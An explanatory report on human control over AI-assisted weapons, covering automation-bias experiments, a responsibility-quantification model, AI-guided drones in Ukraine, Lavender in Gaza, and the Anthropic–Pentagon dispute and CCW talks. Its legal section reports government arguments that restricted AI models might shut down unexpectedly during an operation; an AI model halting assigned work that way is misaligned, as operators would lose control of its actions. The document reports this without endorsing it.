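*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. The researchers first reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

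A robot then agreed with the participant in half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of who was right. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they or the robot had been correct.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% |
| Answers changed when the robot agreed | 1.2% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% |
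| Decisions to fire or hold fire that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% |

The robot's advice contained no information, yet it lowered participants' accuracy by about 18 percentage points when it disagreed with them. They still used some judgement. If their first answers were as accurate in those trials as overall, they changed about 53 per cent of their correct answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. They were also more willing to change an answer from enemy to ally than from ally to enemy, so they were more easily persuaded not to kill than to kill.

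Uncertainty explains part of the result. Participants who changed their answer started with average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Changing their answer did not make them more confident. People who considered the robot intelligent followed it more often, which suggests they were relying on its supposed competence and not merely being polite.

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Every participant received this warning, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped, but most people still deferred to the robot. Many proposals for human control rely on much the same assurance that the final decision belongs to a person.

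Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to reproduce real target identification. Participants had no way to learn that the robot was guessing, and they could not look at the marked image again, whereas a drone crew can often keep watching. Someone who poorly remembers an image shown for half a second has some reason to listen to a second opinion, so not every change of mind was foolish. The experiment shows how easily a machine can sway people who are unsure and cannot check.

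### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

None of these participants received advice from a human, so the experiment does not show whether they would have given way to a person just as often. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 62 American military cadets with an average age of 19. For three months, 41 cadets worked with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one in a simulated command centre, where the assistants helped gather intelligence and check targets.

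The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose between soldiers' lives and civilians' on a five-point scale. One end meant sacrificing all the soldiers to spare the civilians, killing about six million people. The other meant sacrificing the civilians to spare the soldiers, killing about four million. After each cadet had chosen, the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

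About half the cadets changed their choice: 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human. The median answer moved from 2 to 3, towards accepting more civilian deaths. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their choice again, 16 of them back to their original answer.

With groups this small, the study could easily miss a modest difference between robot and human advisers. It also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because someone asked them again. And since the dilemma has no correct answer, the study can't show that the cadets trusted the robot too much. But the result suggests that some apparent automation bias is a more general readiness to take advice. People also deferred to other people's interpretations in Uruzgan, where no machine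 recommended anything.

### How much of the outcome does the person determine?

The experiments measure how often people change their minds. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a more general measure, the share of an outcome that depends on the person rather than the machine. They call this share responsibility, by which they mean causal influence, not blame.

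The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. For a weapon whose software classifies objects and whose operator decides whether to attack, the formula is:

$$\mathrm{Resp}(Z)=\frac{H(Z\mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

*Z* is the outcome for an object (attack or no attack), and *Y* is the software's classification ("target" or "not a target"). *H(Z)* is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the outcome before anyone knows the classification, and *H(Z | Y)* is the entropy that remains afterward. Resp(*Z*) is the person's share, from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the classification always predicts the outcome and 1 if knowing the classification doesn't help predict the outcome at all.

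The two entropies are:

$$H(Z)=-\sum_{z}p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

$$H(Z\mid Y)=-\sum_{y}p(y)\sum_{z}p(z\mid y)\log_2 p(z\mid y)$$

Here *z* stands for each possible outcome and *y* for each possible classification. An outcome has probability *p(z)*, a classification has probability *p(y)*, and *p(z | y)* is the probability of an outcome given a classification. Σ means adding over all possibilities, and log₂ is the logarithm to base 2.

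#### An operator who almost always agrees

In a hypothetical case, software examines 100 objects and labels 20 of them as targets. The operator approves attacks on 19 of the 20 and leaves the 80 unlabeled objects alone.

1. The operator attacks 19 of the 100 objects, so the probability of an attack is 0.19. The entropy of the outcome, *H(Z)*, is about 0.70 bits.
2. For the 80 objects that the software rejected, the outcome is certain, so their entropy is zero.
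3. For the 20 labelled as targets, the probability of an attack is 0.95, which gives an entropy of about 0.29 bits. These objects make up a fifth of the total, so *H(Z | Y)* is 0.2 × 0.29, or about 0.06 bits.
4. Dividing 0.06 by 0.70 gives a share of about 0.08.

The operator determines about 8 per cent of the outcome, even though no attack happens without approval. That share would be zero if the operator approved all 20 recommendations, and about 43 per cent if the operator approved only 10.

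#### Better machines leave less for people to do

Douer and Meyer also calculated the share for an ideal operator, who knows exactly how good the software is and combines its answer with independent evidence in the best possible way. They measured the ability of the operator and the software by how well each can separate real targets from objects that resemble them. In their main example, one object in five is a real target, and the operator and the software's designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake is.

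| Software's ability compared with the operator's | Operator's share of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 100% |
| Equal, both poor | 60–80% |
| Equal, both good | 40–60% |
| More than twice | Below 20% |
| More than three times | Close to 0% |

Even a perfectly rational operator therefore has little influence when the software is much better at the task. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading. Such a requirement may leave a person legally responsible for results they hardly affected, as nearly happened to the officer in the F/A-18 case.

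The operator's share rises if the operator and the designers disagree about how serious mistakes are. When the software is three times as able as the operator, a large disagreement raises the share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. An operator who cared much more about civilians than the designers did would overrule the software more often, even knowing it was better at recognising targets.

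But a larger share is not always better. In the invented example, the operator might have rejected the one object that was really a school bus, or one at random. The share is 8 per cent either way, because the formula measures how much people's answers vary from the machine's, not whether they were right. A government could also raise its operators' share by buying worse software. In Holbrook's experiment, the robot was guessing, so a person who knew this would have ignored it and had a share of 100 per cent. Participants' final answers matched the robot's in about 79 per cent of trials, which makes their share about 75 per cent if "enemy" and "ally" were equally common among the answers.

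The model also leaves out time, so it treats an operator in the loop the same as one on the loop. Yet if a Patriot operator hesitates, the system holds its fire in semi-automatic mode and fires in automatic mode. Douer and Meyer present their model as a first step and list time pressure among the factors it still has to include.

The measure is most useful as a warning. A share close to zero means either that the software leaves nothing to correct or that the operator is not really checking. The formula cannot show which, but an army that recorded its operators' decisions could find out by inserting known errors into the recommendations during exercises.

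### From volunteers to trained crews

Real crews could be either more or less trusting than the people in these experiments, because they know their equipment, can often ask for more information, and may face an investigation if they are wrong. Over months they can also learn when a system fails, which Holbrook's participants could not do in 12 trials without feedback.

However, a crew usually works with a system that is right most of the time. Long periods without errors encourage people to stop checking, according to Hawley, and operators who rarely act for themselves become slower to notice a problem and take over. Crews also work under orders and sometimes under attack. The Patriot operators were fully trained by the Army's standards, and their training made them trust the computer more.

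The experiments are good evidence that people with normal judgement defer to a machine when they are unsure, and the accidents show that military training does not necessarily prevent this. The 58 per cent figure should not be applied to any real weapon, because a crew's rate would depend on how often the system had been right before, how long they had to decide and what else they could see. The same applies to analysts who approve targets that software recommends, as Israeli analysts have done in Gaza, though they may have more time than a Patriot crew.

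### Which remedies has anyone tested?

More time to decide would probably have saved the Tornado, but none of the experiments compared groups given different amounts of time. Extra time helps only if people use it to look for new evidence. The strike cell in Kabul followed the car for eight hours and still misjudged who was in it.

Giving operators independent information has the strongest theoretical support. In Douer and Meyer's model, operators have significant influence only when they add something the machine lacks, such as a separate source of evidence or better judgement. The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both wanted crews to get more information from other radars and headquarters. The cadet study weakly suggests that a second, opposing recommendation can undo the effect of the first. But 28 of 30 cadets shifted again after hearing the second, so they may simply have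 followed the most recent recommendation. Tossell and colleagues suggest presenting the competing considerations together, which their experiment did not test.

Holbrook and colleagues found no difference in people's decisions between a robot in the room and one on a screen. In a second experiment, participants trusted the most human-looking virtual robot slightly more than the least human-looking one, but in most cases they gave way when the robot disagreed, whichever version they saw. Making a system look less like a person would therefore reduce this deference only slightly. Neither experiment tested a display that explained the machine's reasons or showed how often it had been wrong.

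As remedies, the Army developed new Patriot software and a larger command team to replace the two people who had made firing decisions inside a van. It trained a unit to test the new software and team between autumn 2005 and summer 2006. In the test, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent", Hawley reported. But the unit had not reached its training goals, so the test does not show whether the new arrangement would have worked with a well-prepared crew.

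By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and was teaching operators how to question its classifications. But it had barely lengthened the training, and crew members still moved to other jobs before they became really skilled. Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. He wanted trainers to use difficult cases that show crews when to trust the system and when to check it.

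Hawley does not think people should approve every shot. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on checking each one may let some through, so too little trust can also kill people. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force accepted that risk by barring Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without its own controllers' approval. No Patriot fired again in that campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so nobody learned whether approval would have arrived in time.

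## 2020 to 2026: machines take over more of target selection

A Patriot crew had between a few seconds and a minute to approve a shot. A Ukrainian drone pilot often cannot control the drone in the last seconds of an attack, because Russian jamming has cut the link. Ukraine has responded by letting onboard software finish the attack, and some of its newer drones can also search for targets. In Gaza, Israel has used software earlier in the targeting process, to propose people and buildings for attack.

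### A pilot picks the target and software finishes the attack

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, whose pilots wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. The drone carries a small warhead and destroys itself on impact. Commands and video usually travel by radio, and the link is most likely to fail near the target, where the drone drops behind trees and hills that block the signal and gets closer to the enemy's jammers. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer 500 metres from the drone reaches it about 400 times more strongly than an equally powerful transmitter beside a pilot ten kilometres away.

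Soldiers call the remedy "target lock", and engineers call it terminal guidance. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian summary of a Business Insider report, describes it with the help of Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies combat lessons for a drone regiment. An attack goes roughly like this:

1. The pilot flies to the area and finds a target on the video, say an armoured vehicle.
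2. The pilot marks the vehicle on the screen, and the software stores what that part of the picture looks like.
3. In each new frame, the software finds the patch that matches best and steers towards it.
4. Jamming cuts the link. The pilot's screen goes blank, but the software carries on comparing frames and steering.
5. The drone hits the vehicle, or whatever else the software has followed by mistake.

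Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* that the software typically takes over for the last several hundred metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the pilot's information has little time to go out of date. Such a drone would be semi-autonomous under the American directive, like a fire-and-forget missile, because a person selected the target vehicle.

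The Reaper's camera had a similar tracker, but its crew could take over when the tracker slipped, which nobody can do once a drone has been jammed. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tested such software told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with vehicles driving over uneven ground. An enemy can also put out dummy vehicles, a countermeasure that LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses.

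### How many drones, and how often they hit

The most useful figures are more than a year old. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, estimated that about 10,000 of the drones Ukraine bought, or 0.5 per cent, were AI-guided, but cautioned that the real number might be much higher (Breaking Defense, 2025). She also estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, which would have been about a million.

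It is unclear whether Ukraine came close. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reported that both sides had struggled with machine learning on drones and had turned to fibre-optic drones, which unwind a thin cable as they fly so that a jammer cannot break the link. But Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates the large-scale use of AI guidance on short-range drones to 2025 and on longer-range, fixed-wing drones to 2026.

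The figures for hit rates are weaker. Breaking Defense reported that an AI-guided drone was three or four times as likely to hit its target as a remote-controlled one. According to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, an unnamed Ukrainian official had told Reuters in 2024 that the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent. A fourfold improvement is possible only if pilots hit with 25 per cent of their drones or fewer, so it cannot describe the same conditions as the official's figure. Pilots' hit rates may be that low where jamming is heavy. Hit rates also do not measure whether the pilot marked the right object.

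### Drones that search for a target

A pilot must see the target to use target lock. This is harder with drones that Ukraine sends against supply routes far behind the front, because the link may fail long before they arrive.

Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) gives the defence ministry's account of how such a drone navigates and looks for targets. The drone works out its position by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land below with stored satellite images, so it does not need satellite navigation, which the Russians jam or falsify. Near the target, other software examines the video for military equipment. Typically, this kind of program has learned from many labelled pictures and draws a box around anything it recognises, with a label and a score.

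If the link still works, the operator can look at the box and accept or reject it. The drone is an autonomous weapon if the software picks a box and attacks by itself. The same drone can work either way, like the South Korean sentry gun.

Accounts of the Hornet, a mid-range attack drone, differ on this point. Zhluktenko says that its operator controls it through an onboard Starlink terminal, and that target lock helps when a steep dive breaks the connection. He maintains that every system on the battlefield keeps a human in the loop to a considerable degree. But Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, drawing on a BBC report).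 Both may be right if operators normally confirm the target and leave the choice to the software only when the link is lost, but neither account shows how often that happens.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the study behind Bondar's figures, found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. Later reports suggest that this has begun to change. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said that once an operator has guided a drone to the target's area, the drone can search for and identify the target independently, even without contact. He thought complete autonomy too risky because an error during a 200-kilometre flight might endanger civilians or friendly troops.

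Software can also change the decision while a pilot is still in charge. In *«Знайшов – уразив»* (Martyshchenko, 2026), one soldier said the AI recognised targets a kilometre away that the pilot might not even see. A pilot who approves such a target before the drone gets closer can rely only on the software's label. Participants in the automation bias experiments were in much the same position when a robot contradicted them about an image they could no longer check.

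#### Tanks, bombers and lorries

Weapons that search for their own targets work best where everything that looks like a target is one. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and attacked several air bases, an operation it called Spider's Web. According to UNIAN, Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and said that some drones, after losing their signal, followed a planned route with the help of AI and armed their warheads automatically on detecting a target. People had chosen the bases and the aircraft in advance. A bomber on a military airfield is about as clear a target as the radars that the Harpy attacks, and civilians are unlikely to be beside it.

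Military supply lorries on a public road are much harder to identify. Suppose 1,000 lorries use a road in a day and 50 of them are military. Software that classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly would mark about 48 military lorries and about 48 civilian ones as military. A person who sees a lorry leave an ammunition depot has evidence beyond the lorry's shape. Under the ICRC's proposal, which would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, a drone could search for tanks but presumably not for ordinary lorries.

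Commanders can reduce the risk to civilians by choosing roads with little civilian traffic. Ukrainian drones that dropped mines had already led to travel restrictions on a section of the R-280 highway in occupied southern Ukraine in May 2026, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. But a commander would have to know who still used the road on the day of the attack, and a drone that has lost its link cannot report that a bus has appeared.

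### What the UN panel reported about the Kargu-2

The best-known claim that a drone hunted people on its own comes from Libya. In spring 2020 the UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, attacked the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors an arms embargo for the UN Security Council, reported in March 2021 that in this offensive armed drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

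That May, New Scientist reported that drones might have attacked people fully autonomously for the first time. Other outlets soon reported this as fact, and some wrote that a robot acting alone had killed a person for the first time.

The panel itself did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or had chosen its own target in an attack. Its remark about programming describes what the weapon could do. Its account of the attacks lists the Kargu-2 alongside ordinary armed drones and other exploding drones, and "remotely engaged" could also describe an attack by an operator watching a screen. The panel had little reason to determine whether the weapon chose its own targets, since sending it to Libya broke the embargo either way.

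The head of STM, the manufacturer, said in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, but the company had previously advertised an autonomous mode. The human role in Libya therefore remains unknown, and nobody has published a flight log that might reveal it.

### Lavender and The Gospel

The Israeli systems reportedly used in Gaza are decision-support systems, software that proposes targets to people who then decide, and that does not itself fire weapons. Most of what the public knows about them comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham's reporting in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew partner, Local Call.

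The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli military said in November 2023 that the system quickly produced targets for intelligence staff to examine, and that the aim was "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the person's own identification. A match is valuable confirmation if staff reach their conclusion independently, but they have less reason to look for errors if they have learned that agreement is the goal.

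Lavender identifies people as potential targets. In April 2024 Abraham published the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The software learned from data about known members and looked for similar patterns in others, such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. Early in the war it marked up to 37,000 people as suspects.

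The officers said the army approved the use of these lists after checking a sample of several hundred people by hand, although about one in ten of them had little or no connection to the armed groups. One officer said he then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and described himself as a "stamp of approval". Another program alerted the army when a marked man had entered his home, and the army often bombed him there with his family. The officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths when targeting a junior militant.

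At 20 seconds each, one person working eight hours a day could approve all 37,000 names in 26 days. If the error rate found in the sample applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the names would be wrong, and checking that a target is male would catch very few of them. Such approval is close to Article 36's example of a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. The speed was partly a human choice, because officers could have spent an hour on each name but commanders wanted many targets quickly.

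The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people whom troops could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of the law and of military orders.

The two accounts conflict mostly over what officers did with the output. Both might describe a database that combines sources and ranks people by their links, and officers under pressure could have spent only 20 seconds on a check even if written rules required them to check independently. But the evidence for 20-second checks comes from a few anonymous officers, who may have seen only part of the work. Neither the military's records nor an independent investigation is public, so outsiders cannot tell how many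 attacks followed such brief checks.

### American programmes for large numbers of drones

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. When the two years ended, deliveries were in the hundreds, according to press reports, and the Department of Defense handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The systems bought under Replicator were autonomous only in a loose sense. For example, an operator picks the target on a screen for the Switchblade 600, an exploding drone that was among the first weapons chosen.

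A larger programme, Drone Dominance, began in 2025. That December the Department asked manufacturers for more than 300,000 cheap attack drones over about two years. The programme drew on Ukraine's use of FPV drones, which people fly. The Air Force is also developing the "loyal wingmen" of its 2009 plan, jet-powered drones that will accompany crewed fighters. The drones can fly much of a mission by themselves, but the Air Force says they will use weapons only when a person directs them to.

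These statements describe current practice, which the Department's directive would allow to change. The directive requires human judgment, but the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this need not mean a human in the loop. The use of many drones at once makes such a change attractive. One pilot can fly several FPV drones in a day, one after another, but an army launching 500 together would need 500 pilots or software that could do some of their work.

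### AI companies and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Department and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, disagreed over autonomous weapons. In July 2025 the Department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four developers of advanced AI models, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's model, Claude, was used for intelligence analysis and operational planning, among other work. The Department then asked the companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

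Its chief executive explained why on 26 February 2026, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Amodei (2026) called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he thought the most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the safeguards such weapons needed did not yet exist. He said the company had offered to help improve their reliability, but the Department had not accepted. His position is closer to Cummings's demand that a weapon pass objective tests than to PAX's view that a machine should never decide to kill.

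Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Department, replied that Amodei wanted "to personally control the U.S military", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The Department's more substantial argument was that a private company should not be able to constrain military action. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reported that government lawyers added that Anthropic's restrictions made it unclear what Claude could do and might disable a system during an operation.

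On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage or infiltrate military systems. No American company had publicly received that label before. Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

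Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation on 27 August as "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had punished Anthropic for its views. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

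On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Both cases concern Hegseth's powers and the company's rights, so neither is likely to settle how much control people must have over a weapon.

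#### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department within days of Anthropic's refusal. The company says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the clause it published bars the technology from independently directing them only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since the directive requires human judgment but not a human in the loop, the clause by itself may exclude very little.

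OpenAI's other safeguards include supplying the models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, running its own safety filters, and having its staff take part in the work. It also says that the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so a later change to the directive would not loosen the contract. The cloud restriction is probably the strongest safeguard, because a drone that has lost its link cannot use a model in a data centre. It would do less to stop a model from directing drones that stay connected, so the filters and staff matter more there.

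As of April 2026, there was no public evidence that the Department had put Claude or any other leading general-purpose model into an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the models were already used in the wider targeting process. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a Washington Post report that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran. There is no public information on what the model contributed to particular strikes or how people checked its work. Neither company's ban on autonomous weapons would forbid a system like Lavender, in which software proposes a name and an officer approves it.

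### Which of the Afghan conditions still hold

American drone crews in Afghanistan faced no enemy fighters, and their control link usually worked. The reliability of the link has changed most since then. Along the front in Ukraine, the enemy jams control links every day, and drones without onboard guidance or a cable often miss their targets.

Drone pilots also have less time to decide. A Reaper could circle for most of a day while its crew waited for a better view, but an FPV drone's battery lasts minutes, and its pilot has to choose a target before it runs out. Ukraine can hardly spare the hundreds of people that each patrol over Afghanistan took, and it hopes that one operator will eventually handle many drones.

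The targets also differ. Afghan insurgents looked like their neighbours, whereas Russian armour, aircraft and air-defence systems have shapes that software can learn from plentiful footage. This removes the main technical obstacle to recognising military equipment, but not people. No system described here has reliably distinguished a fighter in civilian clothes from a farmer by appearance. Lavender used data on phones and contacts instead, and according to its own users it was wrong about one person in ten.

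Armed forces still say that people authorise attacks. They lost little by requiring this in Afghanistan, but a Ukrainian commander who insists on it today has to give up some targets that a drone cannot reach without losing its link to the operator.

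## 2016 to 2026: states negotiate a rule on human control

As armed forces gave software a larger part in choosing targets, diplomats in Geneva tried to write down what people would still have to do. The CCW's informal meetings in 2014 and 2015 had made "meaningful human control" a common phrase but had not produced a text. After a third meeting in 2016, the treaty's Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. All 128 current members of the treaty can take part.

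The group decides by consensus, so in practice a text passes only if no state objects. Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel are all members, so anything the group agrees has their consent. But each can also hold out for weaker wording.

### Principles, proposed bans and a declaration

In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. It affirmed that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The only standard for the human role was "human-machine interaction" that keeps the use of a weapon lawful, which could take different forms at different stages of the weapon's life. The word "meaningful" does not appear in the principles, and accepting them did not require a government to give up any weapon.

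The ICRC, which had declined to call for a ban in 2015, proposed new binding rules in May 2021. It wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target and on the length, area and scale of an attack. Armed forces would use them only where there were no civilians, and people would have to supervise them and be able to intervene.

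This approach avoids some of the difficulty of defining "meaningful", because a commander can tell whether a weapon will search for two hours or ten, but may not know whether an approval was informed enough.

The United States preferred an agreement without legal force. In February 2023 it published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised with other governments that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but not Russia or China. The declaration covers all military uses of artificial intelligence, including decision-support software, which the CCW talks mostly leave aside. Governments that endorse it promise to test their systems, train people to avoid automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also promise that their personnel will exercise "appropriate care". The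 declaration bans nothing, and each government judges its own compliance.

### A draft without a decision on its legal form

In November 2023 the CCW's members asked the expert group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a binding protocol, like the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, or a document with no legal force, so states that disagreed about whether it should be binding could work on the same text. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, reminded delegates that they had to produce this and "nothing less, but also nothing more", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the opening of the group's last session.

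In den Bosch introduced a draft in 2024, known as the rolling text, and revised it during the talks. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. Much of the argument concerned when a person has to act. According to Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked for an online consultation in May 2025 whether control could be indirect and whether it could come before activation. Delegates were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). At the September meeting, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft.

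The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 retained that phrase. It stated that such judgement and control "is needed" to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons lawful, and that states "should" ensure it through measures such as these:

- A person makes the legal assessment, within a responsible chain of command.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
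- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The limit on the number of engagements comes closest to Article 36's original demand for control "over individual attacks", because a person would have to decide again after a certain number of strikes. The measure on deactivation may not require that a person be able to stop an attack. A drone that destroys itself when its battery runs low would arguably satisfy it, even if nobody could call the drone back when a bus appeared.

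The draft also called for states to reduce automation bias and provide displays that people can understand. These measures would have mattered to the Patriot crews of 2003, but they would not apply to a system like Lavender unless it formed part of a weapon that also attacked by itself.

The chair circulated a draft final report on 7 July 2026. The ICRC thought it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but objected that it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people and no longer limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC feared that police would use autonomous anti-personnel weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. It also feared that armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the July text or a stronger one, and singled out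 the paragraph on the human role.

### "Human judgement and control" becomes "control and human judgment"

The group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. To win over reluctant states, the chair suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Delegates spent much of the week on this reversal, because "human" applies only to judgment in the new order.

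Israel welcomed the change. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate argued that the old phrase suggested continuous human control of a weapon in operation. People might instead exercise judgment, the delegate said, when they design the weapon, plan the mission and decide to activate it. Britain also supported the change. Its delegate considered human judgment the essential requirement, and control by people only one part of the controls that keep a weapon lawful.

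Pakistan's delegate replied that people take every measure of control, just as they make every judgment. People set the area, the time limit and the target description. If the text mentioned "control" without "human", a government might claim that a machine could control itself. This concern resembles the objection to Roff and Moyes's test, which allowed "another system" to intervene in place of a person. Greece was less worried, because the next sentence of the chair's proposal said that humans exercise the control.

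That sentence was more contentious than the word order. In it, the chair proposed that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would be lawful. Norway objected that a decision before activation would then always be enough. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires constant care to spare civilians, so a commander may have to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Pakistan added that a state could comply by making this determination in good faith, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards.

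Israel objected to the same sentence for the opposite reason. It thought the chair was demanding a human determination for each use, which the law of war does not require. It wanted the text to require lawful use and let states decide how to achieve it. Israel, the United States and Turkey have not joined the 1977 protocol, which may partly explain why Norway's argument based on it did not settle the matter.

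Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgments while the weapon is operating. Singapore's delegate answered that air defence crews have no time to intervene, and that a duty of constant control would contradict the idea of an autonomous weapon. Norway replied that the duty would apply only when the law required a new judgment. On that reading, the crew of a ship's defensive gun on the open sea could make their judgment when they switched it on, but a commander whose drone searched a road for hours would need some way to act on later information.

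The ICRC took a position between these two. Its delegate said the law does not necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in a particular attack. The ICRC therefore treated the listed measures as the minimum. Israel and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted to put "where appropriate" before the list. The chair had dropped the limit on the number of engagements from his suggestions, and the ICRC, Norway, Nigeria and others asked him to restore it.

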